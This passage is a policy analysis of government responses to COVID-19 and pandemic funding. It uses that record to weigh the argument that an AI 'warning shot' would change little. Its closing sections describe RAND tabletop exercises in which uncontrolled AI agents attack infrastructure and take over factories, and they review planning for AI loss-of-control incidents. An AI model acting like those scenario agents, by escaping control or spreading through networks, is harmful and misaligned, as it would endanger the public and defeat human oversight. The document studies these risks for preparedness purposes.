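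Both of those first vaccines used mRNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. In 2023 Hussain Lalani and colleagues calculated that the US government had spent at least $31.9 billion on mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 and the research behind them. Only about $337 million of that was spent before the pandemic, over more than three decades. Nearly all the rest went to buying doses.

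The early money was about 1 percent of the total, and the vaccines would have taken much longer without it. The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) credits their speed to nearly 20 years of federally funded coronavirus research, which began after outbreaks of two related diseases, SARS and MERS. That research identified which protein a vaccine should target and how to stabilise it. Companies could therefore design vaccines within days of learning the virus's genetic code, and the whole process, including testing, took 314 days.

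### What Congress did with the preparedness plan

In September 2021, the White House published a plan for the next pandemic. It called for $65.3 billion above existing budgets over seven to ten years, or about 1.4 percent of what Congress had just spent on COVID-19 relief. Its goal was to have a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days of recognising a threat, enough doses for the United States within 130 days, and enough for the world within 200.

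The White House put the damage from COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, including a monetary value for deaths and illness. If a similar pandemic came every 20 years, the average cost would be $800 billion a year. The plan would cost between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion a year, so it would pay for itself by averting little more than 1 percent of the damage. Even if the expected damage were a tenth as large, the plan would only need to avert about 12 percent of it.

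The plan included $41 billion for vaccines, treatments and tests, and $5.4 billion for monitoring. Only $2 billion, about 3 percent, was for laboratory safety, biosecurity and deterring biological weapons. Much like the American biodefence budget after 2001, the plan put far more money into preparedness than into prevention.

ASCP's *Biden Administration Seeking $65B For Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) reported that the administration wanted Congress to provide at least $15 billion immediately. The administration asked for more the following spring and then scaled back.

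| Request | Amount | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of September 2021 | $65.3 billion over 7–10 years | The House passed a bill with about $10 billion for public health and preparedness together, and the Senate never passed it |
| Budget of March 2022 | $88.2 billion over 5 years | Did not provide it |
| Budget of March 2023 | $20 billion | Did not provide it |

Congress did increase the ordinary budgets. BARDA, Project BioShield and the national stockpile together received about $2 billion in fiscal 2020 and $2.8 billion in fiscal 2024. The increase of $0.8 billion was roughly a tenth of the plan's annual cost, and inflation offset much of it. Some emergency money also had lasting effects, such as the $1.75 billion for genetic sequencing of viruses in the relief law of March 2021. This spending may help explain why the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) could report progress on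 several of the plan's aims a year later, although Congress had never funded the plan itself.

By then, lawmakers were also tired of paying for the current pandemic. In March 2022 congressional leaders dropped $15.6 billion for COVID-19 from a spending bill. In 2023 Congress took back almost $30 billion that agencies had not yet spent, though it spared a $5 billion programme for better coronavirus vaccines. Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but the Trump administration left it with almost no staff in 2025.

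The Trump administration then cancelled existing projects. In May 2025 the health department ended its support for a Moderna mRNA vaccine against bird flu, for which it had promised more than $700 million. In August Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced that the department would end 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. He argued that such vaccines protect poorly against upper airway infections and said the department would invest in other kinds. Many vaccine researchers replied that the COVID-19 vaccines had prevented millions of deaths, and that no other proven method lets manufacturers respond to a new virus so quickly. In December CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines for epidemics, offered up to $54 million to keep Moderna's bird flu vaccine in trials.

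These cancellations were deliberate, not a result of neglect. Kennedy was acting on a widespread belief that governments had responded badly to the pandemic. The *Washington Post* found that by early 2023 at least 30 states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials. A warning shot can therefore leave a government with less authority to deal with the next event, particularly if the emergency measures were unpopular.

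### The Pandemic Fund

Most new diseases can spread for some time before they reach a country with good laboratories, so wealthy countries have a selfish reason to pay for monitoring elsewhere. In 2022 governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries prepare. Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges* compares those pledges with an estimated financing gap of $10.5 billion a year in lower-income countries.

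The World Bank's accounts show how much money the Fund has actually received. The total, including investment income, is what the Fund holds plus what it has paid out.

- By June 2024, according to the World Bank (2024), the Fund held $1,264 million and had paid out $111 million, a total of about $1.4 billion.
- By June 2025, according to the World Bank (2025), it held $1,615 million and had paid out $286 million, a total of about $1.9 billion.

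About $0.53 billion therefore came in during the year to June 2025, 5 percent of the estimated yearly gap. Nearly three years after the Fund's creation, only $225 million had gone to projects.

The Pandemic Fund has been promised more money than it has received. In 2024 it tried to raise at least $2 billion in new money. The United States offered $667 million and Germany $54 million (Reuters' *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany*, 2024). After a pledging event in Brazil later that year, the total was only $982 million (Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*). By March 2026, 28 countries and philanthropies had committed nearly $3 billion since the Fund began. Countries were applying for more than six times the money available.

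Nobody expected the Fund to close the gap alone. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) calculates that $1.4 billion in grants attracted another $6.1 billion from international partners and $4 billion from the recipient countries. Some of these partners would probably have spent the money on health anyway. But even if all of it was new, the $11.5 billion total from three rounds of grants would cover the gap for little more than a year.

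Projects funded in the first two rounds of grants trained more than 140,000 people, most of them community health workers. They also tracked 31 outbreaks against a standard target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven days to start an effective response. Health workers met the target in 52 percent of outbreaks, up from 14 percent in the previous report. The sample is small, and the figures come from the Fund itself.

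### A treaty without its annex

In December 2021 WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. No country can ratify the agreement until the annex is finished (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). It would then need 60 ratifications to take effect. Until then, manufacturers have no duty under it to give WHO at least 10 percent of their vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic, or to reserve another 10 percent for it at cost.

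During COVID-19, developing countries shared samples and genetic data quickly but were among the last to get vaccines. African governments and their allies now want companies to sign binding contracts with WHO before they see any data on a dangerous pathogen. Once a genetic sequence is on the internet, anyone can use it, and the country that supplied it has nothing left to bargain with. The European Union prefers open databases. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called the other side's approach transactional and complained that the annex was keeping the whole agreement "hostage". A contract would protect poor countries against broken promises, but any delay in signing one could delay the vaccine for everyone.

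Governments missed their original deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations at the September talks saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. The account comes from the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. One of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum, in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). A fast-growing Ebola outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic of Congo at the time.

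The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with no final text, and the main treaty inspired by COVID-19 still has no legal force nearly seven years after the virus emerged. Negotiators reported significant progress and planned three more sessions for early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Governments again promised to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

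The United States will not be a party to the pandemic agreement. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a Canadian report hostile to the agreement, gives the same date. The United States had been WHO's largest government donor. With its funding ending, WHO's members cut the organization's planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

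### Why the money recedes

Health officials called this pattern "panic and neglect" before COVID-19. *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, a 2017 report by a working group the World Bank convened, followed the West African Ebola epidemic, for which Congress had approved $5.4 billion in December 2014. In February 2016, as the Zika virus spread through the Americas, President Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight it. Congress took more than seven months to provide $1.1 billion, and in the meantime the administration redirected about $500 million of unspent Ebola money to Zika.

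The best-known explanation is that voters are to blame. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared how American counties voted in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with how much federal money was spent there on disasters. They separated spending on relief after a flood or storm from spending on preparedness for the next one. Because they followed the same counties over time, lasting differences between counties could not easily explain the results.

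Counties that received more relief gave more votes to the president's party. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent saved about $15 in future damage. Politicians appear to have responded to these incentives. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief in this period and less than $200 million on preparedness.

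The $15 figure is probably too high for a typical project, because it relies on projecting benefits far into the future. The National Institute of Building Sciences, an American research body, estimated in 2019 that federal grants to protect buildings and towns save about $6 for every dollar spent. That would still be an excellent return, so the lower figure doesn't resolve the puzzle.

Voters may not be as short-sighted as Healy and Malhotra's title suggests. *Preventing Prevention*, a 2019 paper by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, uses a mathematical model to show that voters who care about the future can still have good reason to distrust spending on prevention. Before a disaster, they can't easily tell whether a politician is building a necessary flood wall or rewarding a friendly contractor, whereas the need for relief afterwards is obvious. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor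 have since argued that the public does support preparedness and that legislators fail to make use of this. Their argument suggests that politicians have more room to act than they think, but it doesn't overturn Healy and Malhotra's result, because people may favour preparedness in a survey and still not vote on it.

All this research concerns storms, floods and similar disasters, whereas everyone experiences a pandemic at once. But budget rules also favor relief over preparedness. Congress can label relief as emergency spending, which exempts it from the usual limits, while preparedness has to compete with schools and hospitals for money every year.

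Timing also mattered. The White House published its plan in September 2021, six months after the last big relief law passed. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was already closing when a detailed solution arrived. We can't know whether Congress would have accepted $65 billion for the next pandemic as part of that $1.9 trillion law, but it would have been much easier to ask for than a separate bill.

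International funding has another weakness. If Germany pays for a laboratory in Malawi that detects an outbreak early, France benefits just as much, so every government would like the laboratory but would prefer another government to pay for it.

### What lasted

The record looks better outside the annual American budget. In 2021 the European Commission set up HERA, an authority for health emergencies, with a planned budget of €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. The EU also pays several manufacturers about €160 million a year to keep capacity ready for 325 million doses of vaccine. Britain, Canada and Australia have each signed a ten-year agreement with Moderna, which built mRNA factories there. Between emergencies, these factories make vaccines for ordinary winter diseases, which gives governments a reason to keep them open.

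Monitoring has also improved. The United States started a national wastewater testing system in September 2020, which grew to more than 1,000 sites. Sewage can contain traces of a virus from infected people who never see a doctor, and a single test can cover many households. In 2022 health officials in New York tested sewage to track the spread of polio after one man became paralysed. But in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the national system's budget by about four-fifths.

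In 2024 WHO's members also amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and handle outbreaks. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The changes took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The amendments were much quicker than the treaty, probably because governments were changing rules that nearly all of them had already accepted, and had last overhauled after SARS.

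The strongest evidence that governments can learn from an outbreak comes from East Asia. In 2015 MERS infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. The government then let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency and strengthened the legal basis for tracing contacts. It approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases. After SARS hit Taiwan badly in 2003, the government there created a permanent command centre for epidemics. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 900 people in South Korea and seven in Taiwan, compared with about 350,000 in the United States.

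SARS killed 44 people in Canada, more than anywhere else outside Asia, and the government responded by founding a national public health agency. But it let emergency masks expire and threw away about two million in 2019. That same year its early-warning network, once among the best in the world, stopped sending alerts. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed more than 15,000 people in Canada, compared with 25 in New Zealand, which had almost no experience of SARS.

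An earlier outbreak was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a good response. New Zealand and Taiwan also had the advantage of being islands that could control their borders. South Korea, with its busy international airport and crowded cities, lacked that advantage, but its officials used powers and procedures they had created because of MERS. Money alone is a poor guide to which countries will do well. In October 2019, an international index of health security ranked the United States first among 195 countries.

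### A natural pandemic as a warning of an engineered one

Kidd proposed COVID-19 as a warning of weaponised pandemics. Scientists and governments still dispute where the virus came from, but even if its origin was wholly natural, the pandemic showed what an attacker could achieve. A virus that kills about 1 percent of the people it infects, or fewer, can close schools and businesses across the world, and most governments can't contain one once it is spreading. The pandemic gave no evidence of how many people want to start one or would know how.

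Many of the same defences work against both natural outbreaks and attacks. Masks and clean indoor air reduce the spread of an airborne virus whatever its origin, and the White House plan covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks. Faster vaccines would help too, though less reliably. According to the White House, scientists already knew coronaviruses well, but they know less about most other human viruses or would find them harder to contain. The virus that emerged in 2019 was therefore fairly easy to respond to, and an attacker would have strong reason to choose a more difficult one. An attacker could also release a virus in many cities at once, which would leave much less time between the first warning and a global epidemic.

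The measures that prevent natural pandemics and biological attacks overlap far less. Closing wildlife markets can help prevent a natural outbreak, but stopping a weapons programme takes other measures, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA. If governments had taken COVID-19 as a warning about biological weapons, we would expect them to have spent more on preventing attacks, and there is little sign that they did. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, has no inspectors. At its first review conference after the pandemic began, in December 2022, its members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty and added one official to a support staff of three.

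## Gain-of-function research after COVID-19

The United States did take one preventive step because of COVID-19, more than five years after the pandemic began. It restricted gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. By then, the lack of such a restriction had become the main evidence for a well-known argument that an AI warning shot would achieve little.

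### What the research is for

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The experiments suggested that a few mutations might make it spread between them more easily.

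Supporters say gain-of-function research helps scientists predict how viruses will evolve and design vaccines and other defences, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. If health officials know which mutations are dangerous, they can look for them in wild birds. Critics reply that an altered virus could escape, that someone could copy a published method, and that a virus may evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) notes that the risks are hard to calculate and scientists disagree about the benefits.

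The first dispute was over whether to publish the two bird flu papers in full. Michael Imperiale and more than a dozen other government advisers had recommended removing some details. When that compromise failed, the remaining options were to publish in full or not at all. The advisers backed publication, and both papers appeared in 2012.

### From the 2014 pause to the 2024 policy

Federal laboratories had several accidents in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers at another federal site found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill. That October, as The Scientist reported, the government stopped funding new studies meant to give influenza, SARS and MERS viruses new abilities. The pause also interrupted 21 existing projects, though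 NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, later let ten continue.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such proposals one at a time. If NIH expected a project to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen, a panel of officials would weigh the risks and benefits before NIH paid for it. The panel worked in private and saw only the projects that funding agencies sent it, a handful over the next few years. Researchers quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called the restrictions of this period "insufficient to ensure safety and security".

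In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern, such as China. The pandemic and American-funded work in Wuhan prompted a broader policy in May 2024, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), though it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Scientists had to tell their funding agency if a project fell into one of two risky categories, and then agree on a plan to reduce the danger. Violators and their institutions could lose federal funding, according to The Dispatch.

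Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the 2024 policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed that the government would not publish detailed information about the risky projects. The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) set 6 May 2025 as the policy's effective date.

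### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

Nobody has established where the virus came from. The case for a natural origin is that many of the earliest known patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live wild mammals, and that swabs from its stalls contained genetic material from both the virus and raccoon dogs, which can catch it. However, no one has found an animal there that was infected before the outbreak. Those who suspect a laboratory accident point out that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was one of the world's main centres for research on bat coronaviruses, and that China has withheld records that might show where the virus came from. There is still no proof that the institute had the virus, or a close enough relative, before the outbreak.

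American intelligence agencies are divided over the origin of COVID-19. The FBI, the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA have favoured a laboratory-related origin, the CIA with low confidence. Several other agencies leaned towards a natural origin, also with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO expert group said that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without more data from China.

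Proof of a laboratory leak would not show that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic, because a scientist could have caught an unaltered virus while collecting samples from bats. People often confused these possibilities in public debate, partly because NIH had funded experiments in Wuhan that altered bat coronaviruses. Those viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

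Donald Trump and his allies promoted the laboratory theory in the spring of 2020, and some prominent scientists dismissed it as a conspiracy theory. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, accused Anthony Fauci, who headed the institute that awarded the grant, of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci replied that the work did not meet the government's definition. The debate over such research, which had been mostly among scientists before the pandemic, "grew sharper", as Zimmer and Mueller put it. A politician who supported restrictions might now seem to accept the accusation against Fauci, which probably made restrictions harder for Democrats to support and more attractive to Republicans.

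### The executive order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the government to replace it within 120 days. According to the University of Maine's summary of NIH's notice carrying out the order, NIH would end support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for such research everywhere else, at least until the new policy was in place.

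In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. About half the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is treatable.

The replacement policy appeared on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. Under U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), scientists who want federal money must state in writing whether their work could produce any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. What happens next depends on how likely the outcome is:

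- If the work aims at one of the outcomes or carries a substantial risk of it, and the result could seriously harm society, the government will not fund it.
- If the work merely might produce such a result, the scientist and a committee at their institution must assess its risks and benefits and plan changes to the experiment that would prevent the dangerous outcome. A single independent body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.

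A scientist who breaks the rules and their institution can each lose federal funding for up to five years. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists reported no such risk.

The 2024 policy let dangerous work go ahead with an approved safety plan. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the new policy the first explicit prohibition. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist and campaigner Wain-Hobson writes that it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But the policy covers only government-funded research, and according to its text, stopping the rest would require a new law.

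A lot also depends on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences", because the policy now covers any pathogen instead of a fixed list. Lipsitch said the result could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning research that could help prevent or treat disease.

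By late 2026 the order's main practical effect was still the 2025 suspension. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that the flagged projects will stay paused until the agencies issue guidance and set up the independent body. The body was due by 18 October. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 17 November (120 days) and January 2027 (180 days). A summary of the policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, mentions no guidance, though a short newsletter could have left it out.

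### Soares's argument

None of this had happened in October 2022. Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Writing on the forum LessWrong as So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, he recalled having told colleagues early in 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He thought the practice run had gone badly, and his reasoning can be set out in five premises:

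1. COVID-19 was a warning shot for the dangers of research on pathogens.
2. Banning gain-of-function research was an easy response. Governments often paid for the work themselves, and its only backers were a few researchers who found it interesting.
3. Governments did not do it. In Soares's words, efforts to improve policy had achieved "approximately nothing".
4. An adequate response to an AI warning shot would be much harder, because enormous commercial interests favour rushing ahead and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
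5. Governments that fail at the easier task will probably fail at the harder one.

It follows that an AI warning shot would probably not lead governments to respond adequately. His readers attacked the fifth premise first.

### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, wrote in the comments that the only viable counterargument he had heard was that a government can be good at one task and bad at an easier one. COVID-19 is a single example, so on this argument there is still some hope, perhaps 10 percent, that governments will behave sanely on AI. Another commenter, Mau, argued that governments had managed a harder task by slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, which states want far more than altered viruses. LawrenceC accepted the comparison but noted that both superpowers had wanted to keep the bomb from others and could pressure smaller states. He thought AI would be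 harder to control than either because it is so profitable. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", which suggests that AI would be hard to ban.

A commenter called Vaniver defended Soares by pointing out that failure at an easy task is still evidence about harder ones. Mau agreed, but said it was weak evidence for so strong a conclusion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we think governments are equally likely to be good or bad at preventing disasters, and that good ones would fail to ban gain-of-function research 40 percent of the time and bad ones 80 percent. Seeing them fail should then lower our confidence that they are good from 50 percent to 33 percent, which is a real change but far too small to rule out a good response to AI.

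Fabian Schimpf questioned the first premise, arguing that officials had mostly treated COVID-19 as a natural outbreak and so may not have seen it as a warning about laboratories. Another commenter, Roko, thought most people did not realise the research was risky, and predicted significant action if anyone found strong technical evidence of a laboratory origin. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments had also neglected vaccine development, which would help against natural viruses too. He added that officials would find the connection even harder to make with AI, because an early AI accident would resemble the catastrophe he feared much less than a possible laboratory leak resembles a confirmed one. Another commenter, habryka, expected people to explain an AI warning shot away, for example by blaming an evil chief executive.

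This reply is right about many officials but not about voters. In a *Politico* and Harvard poll of July 2021, 52 percent of American adults said the virus came from a laboratory leak. Many people had therefore noticed a possible warning but disagreed about it along party lines. Roko's prediction was also incomplete, because the restriction came without the strong evidence he was waiting for.

Other readers pointed to shocks that produced strong action. Within ten weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers and created a federal agency for airport security. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Congress began paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. These examples show that American politicians can move fast, but they had an enemy to blame in the first case and a willing partner in the second. Strong action may also make matters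 worse. The commenter jacob_cannell pointed out that Western governments responded to scientists' warnings about the atomic bomb by building one.

The last group of replies allowed for partial success. A commenter called NickGabs guessed that there was a 20 percent chance of government action aimed at existential risk from AI, and a 5 to 10 percent chance that it would meaningfully reduce the risk. He considered this large, given the stakes. The commenter elifland estimated the chance that warning shots would turn a future heading for catastrophe into a good one:

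| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| People worried about AI have a good plan ready | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get it carried out | 35% |
| The plan makes the difference | 5% |
| All four | 0.66% |

elifland called these quick guesses, but they show where he disagreed with Soares. He thought the plan had a fair chance of being adopted but would probably not be enough. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who work on AI safety, had never relied much on governments. They hoped a warning shot would mainly change what AI companies did.

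Two shorter comments may weaken Soares's argument more. One reader, mic, asked whether anyone in Soares's circle had put much effort into banning gain-of-function research. If few people campaigned for a ban, the lack of one is weak evidence about what a determined campaign could achieve. Dmitry Zelensky argued that a ban would have been a mistake, in which case governments responded correctly. Many microbiologists would agree with him. The example supports Soares's argument only for people who already think restricting the research was the right response.

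Restricting the research was at least feasible, as the 2014 pause shows. Vaniver mentioned that this pause had lapsed and that a 2021 Senate bill to reinstate it permanently had stalled. The government had stopped funding the work within a few months of accidents that made nobody ill, but took more than five years to do so after a pandemic that killed millions. By the time of the pandemic, the research had become part of a dispute over who was to blame.

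### What the order changes

The May 2025 order weakens the third premise. One government has now restricted the research, so it is no longer true that the warning had no effect. Soares could fairly answer that he was asking for a worldwide ban, and that one country's refusal to fund certain experiments falls well short of that. Scientists in other countries can continue the research, and so can American companies that use their own money.

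How the restriction came about is more informative. Soares doubted that sensible advisers would become more senior and influential over time. He compared that hope to expecting one's own party to become popular, take power and carry out its policies. Something close to that happened with gain-of-function research. The scientific evidence changed little between 2021 and 2025, but Trump, whose supporters largely believed the laboratory theory, won an election. The problem and a possible solution had existed for years, but the restriction had to wait for a change in what Kingdon calls the political stream.

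Party politics also affected the quality of the result. The administration that restricted dangerous experiments also cancelled vaccine projects that would help in the next pandemic. Its first list of suspended projects was poorly targeted, and it discarded the 2024 policy, which Lipsitch had rated highly, just before it was due to start. A later president can revoke an executive order as easily as Trump replaced that policy.

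Soares's conclusion is therefore too strong about whether governments will act, but it holds up better on whether they will act well and in time. A five-year delay on gain-of-function research was tolerable only because no second pandemic began in the meantime.

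## Exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency

Some officials have rehearsed a crisis caused by AI. The research institute RAND ran one of the best-documented exercises in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players had to advise the American president.

Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players took the roles of senior officials on the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Fifty people took part: 7 current or former senior officials, 10 current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one session, only one of the twelve players came from government, while in another, all were current or former officials.

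The organisers revealed the facts in two steps:

1. A cyberattack strikes self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

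### How blame determined the response

In every session the players discussed who was behind the attack, and their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
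| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Essential partner |

The players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly ask China to help secure the world's networks while mobilising against it around Taiwan. A wrong guess in the first week might therefore rule out the right response a week later. The players also said that if they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they would favour stronger action, even if it was disruptive.

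They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The scenario gave the players the right answer after a week, but a real investigation could take years, as the one into the anthrax letters did.

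Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to attack them but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They wanted to shut down the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no detailed list of it, so they started from the government's general list of critical sectors. Players in all four sessions wished the United States had already set up a private channel to China for such an emergency. Two groups argued over whether civilians should destroy robots that might be dangerous. Opponents worried that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

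Smith and his colleagues drew up a list of seven capabilities and five plans from these discussions. Nearly all are forms of preparedness or emergency response, and none would limit the development of advanced AI. This emphasis resembles the American response to the anthrax letters, which put little money into prevention. In every session, some players wanted a plan for developing AI quickly to defend against cyberattacks. But the organisers were mainly collecting ideas for managing a crisis, so the exercise was a poor test of whether officials would support restrictions on AI.

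### Exercises in Europe and Canada

RAND's European branch later developed a different scenario with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. This time, human criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model. The players' own government had funded and promoted the model's developer.

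In the second step, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer but had no such leverage over the new model.

The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. They had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on its developer's account of the risks. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. But they saw that the crisis could create an opportunity to secure money and political support for lasting preparedness.

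Other exercises have covered different dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten American sessions, with 119 participants, about a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

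### What exercises can predict

Exercises are better at exposing gaps than at predicting what governments will do. A player who shuts down a port or a power station doesn't face angry voters, company lobbyists or a lawsuit. The American players knew that their emergency measures would do economic damage, but they had no estimates of how much. Most of them were analysts rather than officials, and RAND altered the scenario slightly between sessions. The organisers also deliberately emphasised loss of control, so the players' fight against AI agents is no evidence that such a crisis is likely.

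Exercises held before COVID-19 identified real problems, but governments had not fixed many of them by the time the pandemic arrived. In October 2016, a British exercise called Cygnus showed that the country's plans were not sufficient for a severe flu pandemic. In 2019, an American exercise called Crimson Contagion revealed confusion among federal agencies about who was in charge.

### Plans for losing control of an AI system

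In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of such incidents and criteria for detecting them, that developers practise their emergency procedures regularly, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents.

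Gruetzemacher (2026) still found very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. However, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". The Chinese authorities are now extending to AI the country's general emergency framework, which has four phases of prevention, warning, response and recovery.

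### Powers over companies, networks and data centres

The American government has several emergency powers that it might use against a dangerous AI system, though Congress wrote them for other purposes.

- **Export controls** can stop foreigners from using American technology. In June 2026 the government ordered the developer Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models. As Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains, Anthropic couldn't separate them from American users, so it had to switch the models off for everyone. A company that could check nationality would be able to keep serving Americans.
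- **The Defense Production Act** lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that its main powers of compulsion were meant for steel mills and tank factories, so their effect on an AI company would depend on what the government demanded. Congress last extended the act through September 2026.
- **The Communications Act of 1934** allows the president to close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Lawyers disagree about how far this covers the internet.

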